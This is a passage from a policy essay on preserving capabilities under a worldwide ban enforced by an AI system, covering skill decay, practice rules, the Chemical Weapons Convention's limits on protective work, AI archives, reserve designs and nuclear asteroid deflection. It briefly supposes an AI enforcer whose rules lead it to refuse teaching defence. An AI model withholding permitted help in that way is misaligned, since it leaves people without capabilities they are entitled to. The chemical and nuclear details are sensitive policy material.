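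A reserve can be much smaller if training is already under way. Suppose new trainees add 0.1 in every period because they started long before the emergency. A stock of 1 then loses 0.1 and gains 0.1 each period, so it never drops below the requirement. A reserve with a working school needs no extra stock to cover the delay, whereas a reserve of ageing experts with no students needs a large extra stock. The school would not be enough if the emergency required a sudden expansion, as German rearmament did.

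### Why a better checker can leave a weaker reserve

Gan and Gan also ask how much skill an organisation would choose to keep. They simulate three organisations that differ only in how good their checker is. Each organisation sets its spending on practice and training to minimise the combined cost of maintaining skill and of missed errors. After a long period in which the checker works, each organisation loses it.

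| Checker | Routine work kept for practice | Staff capability | Errors found while checker works | Errors found when it first fails | Errors found ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least informative | 100% | 5.12 | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Intermediate | 31% | 2.46 | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Most informative | 0% | 0.48 | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

These results follow from how evidence adds up. In the model's units, a person without special training contributes 0.25, the staff's trained capability contributes *K*, and the checker contributes *G*. If the organisation allows false alarms on 5 percent of sound work, the share of errors it finds is

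Φ(√(0.25 + *K* + *G*) − 1.645)

Φ converts a score into a probability using the normal (bell-shaped) distribution, and the threshold of 1.645 keeps false alarms at 5 percent. With staff capability of 0.48, the total is 16.73, of which the best checker contributes 16. The square root of the total is about 4.09, and the organisation finds 99.3 percent of errors. Without the checker, the total falls to 0.73 and the organisation finds 21.5 percent.

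One more unit of staff capability would raise detection from 99.3 to about 99.5 percent while this checker works, but from 21.5 to about 37 percent after it fails. An organisation that expects the checker to work most of the time gains little from paying to maintain the skill, so it lets the skill decline. Even a careful organisation that plans ahead could do this. In the simulation, the organisation bears the full harm from every missed error, and the better checker still lowers its total expected cost.

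An organisation that bears only part of the harm keeps even less capability. With the intermediate checker, an organisation that bears 30 percent of the harm keeps a capability of 0.57 instead of 2.46, and finds 23 percent of errors when the checker fails. Most governments under a worldwide ban would be in a similar position, because each would bear only part of the damage if the enforcer failed and could hope that others had kept a reserve.

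One remedy is a minimum standard, such as requiring an organisation always to be able to find half of errors without its checker. Gan and Gan calculate that this requirement would add about 15 percent to the organisation's costs if it had the best checker, and nothing if it had one of the others. Such a standard can be set without knowing how likely a failure is, which nobody could estimate for the first enforcer of its kind. But someone still has to specify which errors people must be able to find, and Gan and Gan say their framework does not establish protection against unknown kinds of failure.

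People can also compensate for lost skill by being more cautious. If the organisation with the best checker accepts false alarms on 20 percent of sound work, it finds 50.6 percent of errors at the moment of failure. This caution suits decisions that can wait, but it would help much less with mining machines already spreading over inhabited land.

The comparison with a ban is loose because Gan and Gan model error detection, not defence or weapons design. Their organisations also begin to recover as soon as the checker fails, and nearly close the gap within ten periods. After eighty years without teachers or suppliers, people would probably recover much more slowly. But the same incentive would apply to an enforcer, so a reserve would look most wasteful when the enforcer was working best. In *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility*, Rohde (2026) describes a less rational reason for cuts, "capability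 masking". Managers see plausible output from AI and infer that it has replaced the underlying human ability, so they hire fewer beginners and notice the loss only when something breaks.

### Rules that already require practice

Some regulators set a minimum amount of practice. *Operators' Licenses*, in the online edition of American federal regulations (eCFR), requires licensed operators of nuclear power reactors to work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts every quarter to stay active. An operator who falls short must complete 40 hours under supervision, including a full tour of the plant, before returning to duty.

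Operators must also pass a performance test every year and a written examination in each training cycle, which lasts at most two years. They practise some emergencies every year, including loss of coolant and loss of electrical power, and can do so on a simulator. Most operators will never face a serious loss of coolant, so they maintain the skill of handling one almost entirely through rehearsal. This is probably the best evidence that people can stay ready for decades to do something they hardly ever do. The conditions are favourable, though, because the same people run a real reactor between rehearsals and engineers can compare much of the simulator's behaviour with the plant's.

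The rule for American airline pilots is simpler. Under eCFR's *Pilot qualification*, they need three takeoffs and landings in the same type of aircraft within the previous 90 days, which they can do in an approved simulator. A pilot who misses the deadline must make three more with a check pilot observing, including a takeoff with a simulated engine failure. Many domestic pilots stayed qualified this way when airlines cut flights during the pandemic, according to Flying's *Do airline crews have the same recency requirements as GA pilots?*.

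Minimum practice requirements can miss the skill that matters. A pilot who has made three landings may still be unable to navigate without the flight computer, one of the tasks Casner's pilots struggled with most. Gan and Gan cite a 2016 audit that found the Federal Aviation Administration had encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand but was not well positioned to determine how often they did. The reactor rules are better because they require performance tests as well as minimum hours.

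Both sets of rules work only if someone else is still current. A lapsed operator returns under the direction of an active one, and a lapsed pilot flies with a check pilot. If everyone lapsed at once, nobody could supervise the first person back. A reserve would therefore have to stagger its members' practice so that some were always current.

### A reserve inside a ban

The Chemical Weapons Convention shows how a treaty can ban an activity and still let governments keep part of the skill behind it. The convention has 193 member states, and by July 2023 inspectors from the OPCW, the organisation that enforces it, had verified the destruction of all declared stockpiles, including more than 70,000 tonnes of the most dangerous category (OPCW, 2025).

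Soldiers and civilians may still need protection from someone who breaks the ban, and testing masks, detectors and antidotes requires small amounts of the real chemicals. The convention therefore permits work for "protective purposes". The text published by NACWC, India's national authority for the treaty, defines these as purposes directly related to protection against toxic chemicals and chemical weapons.

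The limits on this work are precise. They apply to the chemicals on Schedule 1, the treaty's most tightly controlled list, which includes nerve agents such as sarin. According to US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, the main ones are these:

- A country may hold no more than one tonne of these chemicals in total, and may acquire no more than one tonne in a year. The limit covers research and medicine as well as protection.
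- It must make them at a single small facility, apart from some smaller exceptions. One other site may make up to 10 kilograms a year for protective purposes.
- No reaction vessel at the main facility may hold more than 100 litres, and the production lines must not be set up to run continuously.
- The government must describe a new facility at least 180 days before it opens, then report each year on what it made and what it plans to make.
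- Inspectors visit these facilities and can monitor them with instruments installed on site.

Governments treat the reporting as routine. The UK government's *Chemical Weapons Act annual report 2025* records that Britain submitted information on its chemical defence programme in April 2025 and its plans for 2026 in August. The OPCW inspected 11 Schedule 1 facilities in 2024, including medical and research facilities.

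The treaty's limits on equipment are its most useful feature for anyone designing a reserve. A chemist at one of these facilities can learn to make a nerve agent and test a mask against it, but gets no practice running a large, continuous plant. The treaty thus preserves much of what defenders need while leaving out some of what a country would need to build an arsenal quickly. The separation is incomplete because a tonne of nerve agent could kill a great many people and a trained chemist could help design a bigger plant.

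Some other skills would be harder to divide. The German army under Versailles showed that training officers for defence also prepares them to attack. A reserve for military logistics could perhaps cap the number of vehicles and the distance they travelled, but command has no measurable limit comparable to a 100-litre vessel. AI research under the treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted would be easier to divide, because computation is measurable and the draft already allows smaller training runs under supervision.

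The exception also depends on governments declaring what they have. In 2024 the OPCW was still trying to establish the full extent of Syria's chemical weapons programme, a decade after its inspectors began asking. That programme was hidden rather than licensed, and an AI enforcer should be much better at finding hidden programmes. With a reliable enforcer, the main danger in a licensed reserve would be what its members could do if the enforcer stopped working.

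### AI as the reserve

A cheaper plan would be to store the knowledge in AI systems rather than in people. Digital copies do not retire, and the error-correction methods in *AGI and Lock-in* could preserve an expert's knowledge for as long as anyone wanted it. People would not need licensed facilities, and a future government could ask the AI for instruction when necessary.

Software has already helped people recover lost knowledge. *Deciphering Mary Stuart's lost letters from 1578-1584* (2023) describes how George Lasry, Norbert Biermann and Satoshi Tomokiyo combined a computer search for the key with codebreaking by hand to read more than fifty letters that Mary, Queen of Scots, had written in cipher. An AI that could do both parts of that work might well make sense of an old air defence manual that no living officer understood.

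But ciphers are a favourable case, because all the necessary information is in the text and a wrong solution usually produces nonsense, so the solver can recognise a correct one. An AI trying to recover the Fogbank process from the files would have found no mention of the impurity that mattered, because the original makers did not know about it. The AI might have guessed faster than people did, but somebody would still have had to make a batch to test the guess.

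If the archive ran on the same system as the enforcer, a single fault or cyberattack could also destroy both, and a government that shut down its data centres to contain a hostile AI would lose access to its own instructions. Even without a fault, the enforcer would decide what to release, and a rule against helping anyone prepare for war could make it refuse to teach defence. A separate, weaker AI, kept offline by several governments, would avoid most of these problems. The night-watchman proposal would allow one, since it forbids only rival systems of comparable power.

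The remaining doubt is whether people can learn hands-on work from an AI. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues tested this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. One randomly chosen group could use the internet, and the other could also use the best AI models then available, with some of their safety filters off. Participants received training only in safety and, before they were assigned to groups, in how to use the models.

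Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent), a difference that could easily be due to chance. AI did seem to help people get further. In cell culture, 68.8 percent of those with AI succeeded, about six days sooner than the others, of whom 55.3 percent succeeded. Across all the tasks, the AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues estimate that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI may not have helped.

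Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any AI model. This fits the view that people learn physical skills by watching, though a future AI could make its own videos or follow a learner's hands through a camera. Some of the other difficulties arose because the models often gave wrong genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and newer models should make these errors less often.

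The trial is therefore weak evidence about what AI could teach now, let alone in eighty years. No group had a human teacher, so we can't tell how much better a human teacher would have done. But the trial does show that complex laboratory work is hard to learn alone, since about 95% of participants failed to finish despite having a fully equipped laboratory, commercial supplies and internet access. People reviving a banned practice would have to rebuild most of these first.

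### How few people can keep a skill alive

If some people must go on practising, the next issue is how many. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich offered a simple model in *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (2004). Everyone in each generation tries to copy the best practitioner of the last. Most copies are worse than the original, but they vary, and in a large group somebody may do better. The change in average skill from one generation to the next is

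Δ*z* = −α + β(0.577 + ln *N*)

*N* is the number of learners, α measures how far a typical copy falls short, and β measures how much the copies vary. Skill holds steady or improves only if *N* is at least *e*^(α/β − 0.577). That requires about 83 learners when α is five times β, and more than 600 when α is seven times β. A skill that is slightly harder to copy can therefore need a much larger group.

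Henrich used the model to explain why Tasmanians, whom rising seas cut off from Australia roughly ten thousand years ago, seem to have stopped making bone tools and fitted clothing. He argued that a population of a few thousand was too small to sustain the hardest crafts. Vaesen and colleagues disputed this in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (2016), arguing that neither archaeology nor records of recent hunter-gatherers support a link between population size and cultural complexity. People may also give up a tool because they no longer need it. In a laboratory test by Derex and colleagues (2013), larger groups were better at keeping and improving a difficult design in a computer game, but the task was far simpler than any real craft.

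A modern reserve has advantages that Henrich's learners lacked, including written records, formal teaching and the freedom to choose talented recruits. With these advantages, the American weapons laboratories maintained a very complex skill with between fifty and seventy good designers, although those designers also had several thousand colleagues and, until 1992, regular tests to correct their mistakes. This case is too unusual to establish a minimum, but it suggests that a few dozen experts with strong support are more realistic than a handful.

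Very small groups of practitioners are fragile. If a career lasts thirty years, a group of sixty needs two recruits a year to maintain its size, while a group of six needs only one every five years. Each newcomer to the smaller group would learn without classmates, and a single resignation could stop skills from being passed on. The group would also have few people able to challenge a respected colleague's mistake.

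### Ways to organise a reserve

There are at least five ways to organise a reserve, and each protects some parts of a skill better than others:

| Design | What it preserves best | Main weakness | Usefulness for breakout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Procedures and decisions | Nobody can correct the simulator against current practice | Fairly low |
| Rotating cadres | A wide spread of trained people | Terms may be too short for mastery | High |
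| Sealed archives | Records and designs | Readers may not understand them | Low until someone opens them |
| Exempt communities | Tacit knowledge | Members may come to defend the banned practice | Depends on the skill |
| Scheduled drills | Teamwork, equipment and supply chains | Skill fades between drills | Brief but real |

Simulation is the easiest proposal to reconcile with a ban, since nobody has to make or use anything forbidden. Gan and Gan cite medical research in which simulation combined with focused practice taught particular skills better than ordinary clinical training. Such exercises work best when somebody knows the right answer, but people planning them for a banned activity would become less likely to know it over time.

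Rotating cadres would bring people in for a few years and then return them to civilian life. This would spread knowledge widely and stop a small profession from becoming a lobby for its own work. But weapon designers needed about ten years to train fully, so nobody serving a five-year term would become an expert, and a small permanent staff would have to teach the rotating members. This arrangement would closely resemble the German leaders' army, with the same potential for rapid expansion.

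Sealed archives cost the least and threaten the fewest people. On their own they would fail in the ways that Fogbank and the Saga foundry illustrate, but they would be much more useful to a group that had kept some related skill. Governments could each hold part of an archive, so that no country could open it alone.

An exempt community would be licensed to keep practising a prohibited craft, much as distillers in the Val-de-Travers kept making absinthe illegally while it was banned. This suits crafts that do little harm on a small scale, but not weapons design, because a community that exists to preserve a weapon has strong reasons to believe in its value, as the laboratory at Los Alamos showed. The Stockpile Responsiveness Program is a more cautious version, in which American designers take new weapons as far as prototypes but stop before the forbidden step.

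Of these designs, only scheduled drills could directly measure rebuilding time. A team would periodically have to restore a small part of the lapsed capacity from the archive while inspectors watched and timed the work. Carpenters at Japan's Ise shrine do something similar when they rebuild its main buildings every twenty years, so someone can learn at one rebuilding and lead a later one. Individuals can lose half of a skill within about seven months, so a twenty-year interval would be far too long without shorter exercises in between. Drills could also test whether novices can learn from an AI archive, long before anyone had to depend on it.

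The cheapest sensible combination for most skills is probably an archive, a small school and regular drills, with limits on equipment like those in the Chemical Weapons Convention. Every country in the ban would need access to this reserve, or the hosts would have an advantage if the enforcer failed. Voluntary funding would be unreliable, because each government has reason to let others pay. The treaty that created the ban could require contributions and set a minimum level of performance, much as regulators do for reactor operators. A minimum measured in money or staff numbers would be easier to agree on, but a reserve that no longer worked could still meet it, as American officials discovered when their smallpox vaccine expired.

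## When a banned capability is worth keeping: nuclear explosives and asteroids

Even a well-run reserve might not be worth having. Governments would pay every year for an ability they might never need, and somebody could use it to break the ban. Economists have studied the value of keeping options open since the 1970s, and their reasoning needs only a small addition to cover the risk of misuse.

### The value of waiting

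Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, studied decisions such as whether to develop a wilderness. Development can't be undone, but a developer who waits can still build later. If people will learn more about what the wilderness is worth, waiting has extra value, a kind of option value, that a simple comparison of expected costs and benefits leaves out. The French economist Claude Henry published a similar result the same year.

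The same reasoning applies to a fading skill. Suppose a government can close its last school for a banned skill today, or keep it open for ten years at a cost of 5 and then decide whether to pay 5 more for a second decade. There is a 10 percent chance that people will need the skill in the second decade, when it would be worth 60, and the government will know by the end of the first decade whether they will. The government should keep the school open for now and pay for the second decade only if people will need the skill. It then pays 5 for the first decade and has a 10 percent chance of paying another 5 to gain 60, which leaves it 0.5 ahead on average. If it had to commit to both decades today, it would pay 10 for an expected benefit of 6, and closing the school would be better.

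If there is also a 1 percent chance that somebody uses the school's graduates to violate the ban during the first decade, with a harm of 60, the expected harm is 0.6. That is more than the 0.5 the government stood to gain, so it should close the school after all. A catastrophic violation is irreversible, and so is the loss of a craft. OECD guidance on cost-benefit analysis makes the general point that irreversible effects can lie on both sides of a decision.

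Even without misuse, keeping a capability may have no option value. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that option value arises more widely than economists had recognised, but can disappear when people strongly prefer steady consumption over time.

### A test for keeping or dropping a reserve

A simple yearly test puts the two risks side by side. Keep the reserve if

λ*sL* > *c* + ρ*B*

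| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| λ | Yearly chance of a threat that needs the capability | 1 in 10,000 |
| *s* | Share of the loss that the reserve would avert | 0.5 |
| *L* | Loss from the threat | 100 |
| *c* | Yearly cost of the reserve | 0.001 |
| ρ | Yearly chance of a violation that the reserve adds | Unknown |
| *B* | Harm from the violation | 100 |

With these numbers, the reserve averts an expected loss of 0.005 a year and costs 0.001, a net benefit of 0.004 before counting misuse. Since a violation would do harm of 100, the reserve is worth keeping only if ρ is below 4 in 100,000 a year, or one violation in 25,000 years. No human institution has a record long enough to demonstrate a rate that low, so anyone who claims that a reserve meets this limit is relying on judgement.

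The share *s* is easy to overstate. It should count only the loss that people could not have prevented by rebuilding the capability after they noticed the threat. If the warning time is longer than the time needed to rebuild, *s* is close to zero, however useful the capability would be.

The test also treats every year alike, so it leaves out option value. When its two sides are nearly equal and better information is expected, a government has some reason to keep the reserve for a few more years, provided ρ is small during that time.

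### Asteroids and nuclear explosives

Nuclear explosives are a good case for the test because governments have restricted them for reasons that have nothing to do with asteroids. Sagan and Ostro (1994) point out in *Long-Range Consequences Of Interplanetary Collisions* that the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 and the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 both forbid nuclear weapons in space. They presumed that governments would relax these rules to save civilisation. The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty would rule out a trial explosion anywhere, but it has never entered into force.

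Sagan and Ostro give these average intervals between impacts:

| Diameter of the object | Average interval | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| A few tens of metres | 1,000 years | As much energy as the largest nuclear weapon ever exploded |
| 200 metres | 10,000 years | Possible effects on the global climate |
| 1.5 kilometres | About 500,000 years | More than a billion deaths, mostly from hunger and disease |
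| 2.5 kilometres | 1 million years | Death of a significant fraction of humanity |

These estimates are more than thirty years old. Astronomers have since found the great majority of asteroids wider than a kilometre, so the chance that an undiscovered one will strike is now much lower than the table implies. Comets from the outer solar system may account for up to a quarter of the serious danger, and they are harder to plan for because astronomers might see one only a few months before it arrived.

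Sagan and Ostro average 1.5 billion deaths over 500,000 years, which gives 3,000 deaths a year. Smoking was killing about three million people a year at the time, so a government that cared only about averages would have spent its money on tobacco control. Sagan and Ostro acknowledge the objection that losing a whole civilisation is a different kind of disaster, but answer that other unlikely catastrophes, such as engineered pandemics, would then deserve the same attention.

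### What spacecraft can do without a bomb

In 2022 NASA deliberately crashed a spacecraft into Dimorphos, a small moon of the asteroid Didymos. This mission, the Double Asteroid Redirection Test (DART), was the first full-scale demonstration of a kinetic impactor, according to *Overview of Hayabusa2 extended mission's flyby of Near-Earth Asteroid (98943) Torifune* (2026). The change in an asteroid's speed is

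Δ*V* = β*mv* / *M*

where *m* and *v* are the spacecraft's mass and speed relative to the asteroid, and *M* is the asteroid's mass. β measures the extra push from rock that the crash throws off. It was at least about 2 for DART, meaning that the debris roughly doubled the effect.

A one-tonne spacecraft that hits at 10 kilometres a second with a β of 2 would change the speed of a typical asteroid 60 metres wide by about 8 centimetres a second. An asteroid 1.5 kilometres wide has more than 15,000 times the mass, so the same impact would change its speed by only about five thousandths of a millimetre a second. Over ten years that would move it a few kilometres, and Earth is almost 13,000 kilometres wide.

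Gentler methods, such as pushing an asteroid with an ion beam or pulling it with a spacecraft's gravity, must work beside it for years. A nuclear device that explodes near an asteroid vaporises a thin layer of its surface, and the escaping vapour pushes the rest the other way. This delivers far more push per kilogram launched than the gentler methods do. *Risk-Risk Tradeoff Analysis of Nuclear Explosives for Asteroid Deflection* (Baum, 2019) concludes that nuclear explosives may be necessary only for the largest and most imminent collisions if other methods are available. *Nuclear Nonsolution* (Marcialis, Barlow and Lebofsky, 2018) goes further for asteroids 10 to 50 metres wide, saying that specialists considered the nuclear option long ago and wisely rejected it.

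### Parts kept in storage

The United States has already kept some weapon parts for possible use against asteroids. In a 2014 report on dismantling warheads, GAO found that the National Nuclear Security Administration was keeping sealed uranium components from one type of warhead while senior officials considered this use (p. 41). The agency had declared the parts excess and planned to start taking them apart in fiscal year 2015. The weapons laboratories had called them an "irreplaceable national asset".

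Storing the parts costs little, and they add almost nothing to ρ in a country that already has thousands of warheads. But after nuclear disarmament, the same parts would be among the most dangerous objects on Earth, so a low ρ today is weak evidence of what ρ would be under a ban.

It is also unclear how much *s* the parts would provide. Some of the component types the agency was keeping, for any purpose, had not been opened and inspected for many years. The laboratories recommended reassessing the condition of many of them, but officials told GAO they had no plans to do so. A usable device would also need designers, whose skills fade without testing, a spacecraft, and a fuze that worked in space.

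### The alarm over 2024 YR4

Astronomers discovered the asteroid 2024 YR4 on 27 December 2024. By 18 February 2025 they estimated about a 3 percent chance that it would hit Earth in December 2032, and five days later they had ruled out an Earth impact. But the chance that it would hit the Moon rose to about 4 percent. According to *The Potential Danger to Satellites due to Ejecta* (2025), a lunar impact would be the Moon's largest in roughly 5,000 years and could expose satellites to years' worth of small meteoroid strikes in a few days.

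*Space Mission Options for Reconnaissance and Mitigation of Asteroid 2024 YR4* (Barbee, Vavrina and colleagues, 2025) concludes that deflecting the asteroid was impractical. To avoid breaking an asteroid apart, planners try to change its speed by no more than a tenth of its escape velocity, the speed at which loose rock would fly off for good. For a typical model of 2024 YR4, the limit is about 0.34 centimetres a second. A push within that limit would have worked in late 2028, but no spacecraft designed for the job could be ready by then. The asteroid's mass was also uncertain, with plausible values differing by a factor of fourteen.

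The alternative was to shatter the asteroid and scatter the pieces, which requires a push of at least ten times the escape velocity, or about 34 centimetres a second. The one-tonne spacecraft in the earlier example would have hit hard enough to break the asteroid but not hard enough to scatter the pieces. A nuclear device launched between late 2029 and late 2031 could have scattered an asteroid of this size, but so could a heavier or faster impactor launched between April 2030 and April 2032.

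Barbee and colleagues chose a one-megaton device, partly because it allowed a greater margin for error. If the asteroid had the highest plausible mass, the device would have to explode within 85 metres of its surface. A spacecraft approaching at 10 kilometres a second covers that distance in about nine thousandths of a second. In simulations, a radar fuze worked at speeds up to 15 kilometres a second and nearly always failed at higher speeds, though engineers could adjust it. People who had preserved only the warhead would have to relearn much of what the mission requires.

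The nuclear plan had an advantage that Arrow and Fisher would have recognised, which was that it might leave more time to learn about the asteroid before building began. The two kinetic plans required engineers to start building before the end of 2025. The nuclear plan could perhaps wait until after February 2026, when astronomers hoped to observe the asteroid with the James Webb Space Telescope, because it didn't need an early scouting mission and a large explosive requires less knowledge of the target.

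A few hours of telescope observations settled whether asteroid 2024 YR4 would hit the Moon in 2032, which made them more useful against this threat than any explosive. Barbee and colleagues had expected the observations to change the odds without settling the question. *JWST Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4 Rule Out a 2032 Lunar Impact* (2026) reports that the asteroid will pass about 22,900 kilometres from the Moon's centre, give or take 800. The new orbit also rules out a collision with Earth for the next hundred years, according to AAS Nova's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 Won’t Hit the Moon, New JWST Observations Show* (2026).

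*2019 PDC Mitigation Mission Options* (Barbee, Chodas and colleagues, 2019) describes an earlier planning exercise with a worse outcome. In its imaginary scenario, governments argued over nuclear devices for so long that they never sent any, and relied on six kinetic impactors instead. Three reached the asteroid, and the first impact unexpectedly broke it up, leaving a fragment between 50 and 80 metres wide on course for Earth. The planners then sketched emergency nuclear missions that had to launch within 152 to 336 days. No country that had let its nuclear skills lapse could have met that schedule, so a ready device had a high *s* in this scenario. But even a ready device would not help if governments were still arguing over its use when the warning time ran out.

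### The deflection dilemma

Sagan and Ostro's main objection was that anyone who can push an asteroid away from Earth can also push one towards it. They calculated that about 60 megatons of nuclear explosives could steer the asteroid 1991 OA into Earth in 2070. Once astronomers had catalogued nearly all large asteroids, an attacker might need only a few years to find a suitable one and redirect it. In the test, this danger belongs in ρ, and its *B* is as large as *L* because the result is the same impact.

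Nautilus' *Should We Really Be Messing with Asteroid Orbits* reports Sagan's estimate of about a 1 in 10,000 chance that people would need to deflect a dangerous asteroid in any fifty-year period. That makes λ about 1 in 500,000 a year. If *s* is 0.5 and the reserve costs nothing, ρ must be below one in a million for the reserve to be worth keeping. Sagan thought that, in a century that had produced Hitler and Stalin, misuse was almost certainly more likely than need.

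Sagan and Ostro therefore recommended searching for asteroids now and developing the means to deflect them only after finding a threat. Large asteroids usually give decades of warning, so waiting would add little risk. They assumed that technology would keep improving in the meantime, which a long ban on nuclear work might prevent. Even so, the slowest early nuclear programme took about ten years to reach its first explosion, so a society with forty years' warning could probably relearn how to make the device unless the necessary industries had vanished too. The advice would not work for a comet with a few months' warning, but Sagan and Ostro thought the world could not defend against those anyway.

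Founders Pledge's *Why we don't worry about asteroid weapons* argues that Sagan overstated the risk. A defender can push an asteroid in almost any direction to make it miss, whereas an attacker has to hit a small target and may have to redirect the asteroid again if the defender pushes back. An asteroid would also take months to arrive, could destroy the attacker's own country, and would work only once. Even someone who wanted to kill nearly everyone would find biological weapons cheaper. According to the essay, the danger will probably rise if people settle other planets, because a colony on Mars could attack Earth without suffering the effects.

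This reply is convincing about asteroids as weapons, but it does not show that a nuclear reserve would be safe. Someone who seized the explosives would not need an asteroid, since a city is much easier to hit. Even if nobody stole them, the reserve could do harm by giving governments a reason to keep nuclear weapons. Scientific American describes NASA's case for nuclear asteroid defence as a counterargument to a prominent call for abolishing these weapons.

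Baum's study weighs these effects but reaches no firm conclusion, mostly because it is unclear whether nuclear weapons make war more or less likely overall. If they deter major wars, ρ could be negative. In a summary for the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, Baum judges, with low confidence, that a nuclear deflection programme would tend to increase total risk.

### How an enforcer changes the test

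A reliable enforcer could guard a store of nuclear explosives and stop anyone who tried to misuse it, which lowers ρ. It would probably also deflect the asteroid on its own, which lowers *s*. If it reduced both to a hundredth of what they were, and no other terms mattered, the case for the reserve would be as good as before, because its benefits and dangers would have shrunk by the same factor.

In the first example, the expected benefit falls from 0.005 a year to 0.00005, but the cost of the reserve, *c*, stays at 0.001. The reserve now fails the test even if nobody would misuse it, and its cost would have to fall to a twentieth of its current level to pass. Sealed archives might be that cheap, but a school with full-time staff probably would not be. The enforcer could also watch the sky better than people do, which would lower λ by reducing the number of late discoveries.

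This calculation assumes that the enforcer's failures are independent of the threat. If the enforcer has broken down, or its rules forbid it to respond, *s* returns to its old value just when people need the reserve. But ρ also returns to its old value, because the guard is gone. *B* may be higher than it is today, since a few nuclear explosives would give their owner enormous power over a world that had no others.

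A reserve for that situation would need safeguards that worked without the enforcer. The Aerospace Corporation (2021) proposes an international asteroid-defence agency in which each country's sensitive components stay in separate compartments. Under a ban, one country might hold the uranium parts, another the rocket and a third the fuze. In 1994, Sagan and Ostro dismissed international control as unrealistic. Governments that had agreed to share an enforcer would have settled a much harder question than control of asteroid defence, but after a breakdown they would have to cooperate quickly while trusting one another less.

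### Estimating threats that nobody has foreseen

Researchers can estimate λ for asteroids by counting craters and watching the sky. They have no comparable record for unforeseen threats, and past surprises are a poor guide to dangers from technology that does not exist yet. They also cannot say which capability such a threat would call for, so *s* is as uncertain as λ.

The best-known estimate comes from the philosopher Toby Ord's book *The Precipice*. Ord puts the chance that unforeseen man-made risks cause an existential catastrophe by 2120 at about 1 in 30, where an existential catastrophe is one that destroys humanity's long-term potential, for instance through extinction. He gives asteroids and comets about 1 in a million over the same period, so on these figures the unforeseen risks are more than 30,000 times as likely to cause such a catastrophe.

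The figure of 1 in 30 is a personal judgement, and Ord warns that each estimate could easily be off by a factor of three in either direction. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* expresses doubt that anyone could be even that precise. A commenter there adds that nobody can check such forecasts because the events are too rare and too far off.

Aird's (2020) database of published estimates lists a lower figure of 0.5 percent per century from Dennis Pamlin and Stuart Armstrong. It covers an overlapping but different group of dangers, which look very unlikely now but might turn out worse than they seem. Aird cautions that many of the estimators have seen one another's numbers. Natural threats are easier to bound. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall inferred from humanity's survival for at least 200,000 years that the yearly chance of natural extinction is almost certainly below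 1 in 14,000. No such argument works for man-made dangers, which are mostly new.

The test still gives some guidance. If *L* is 100, *c* is 0.001 and nobody misuses the reserve, these are the smallest values of *s* at which it would pay for itself:

| Estimate | Chance per century | Approximate yearly λ | Smallest *s* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord, three times higher | 1 in 10 | 1 in 1,000 | 1% |
| Ord | 1 in 30 | 1 in 3,000 | 3% |
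| Ord, three times lower | 1 in 90 | 1 in 9,000 | 9% |
| Pamlin and Armstrong | 1 in 200 | 1 in 20,000 | 20% |

On Ord's central estimate, a school of nuclear weapon design would have to avert 3 percent of the expected loss from all unforeseen threats to be worth keeping. That is a lot, because a nuclear explosion would not help against most of them. An enforcer that stopped some man-made threats at their source would lower λ and raise the required percentage. The ability to run hospitals and food distribution without software would be useful in many more emergencies and could hardly help anyone start a war. A ban on weapons would not forbid practising it.
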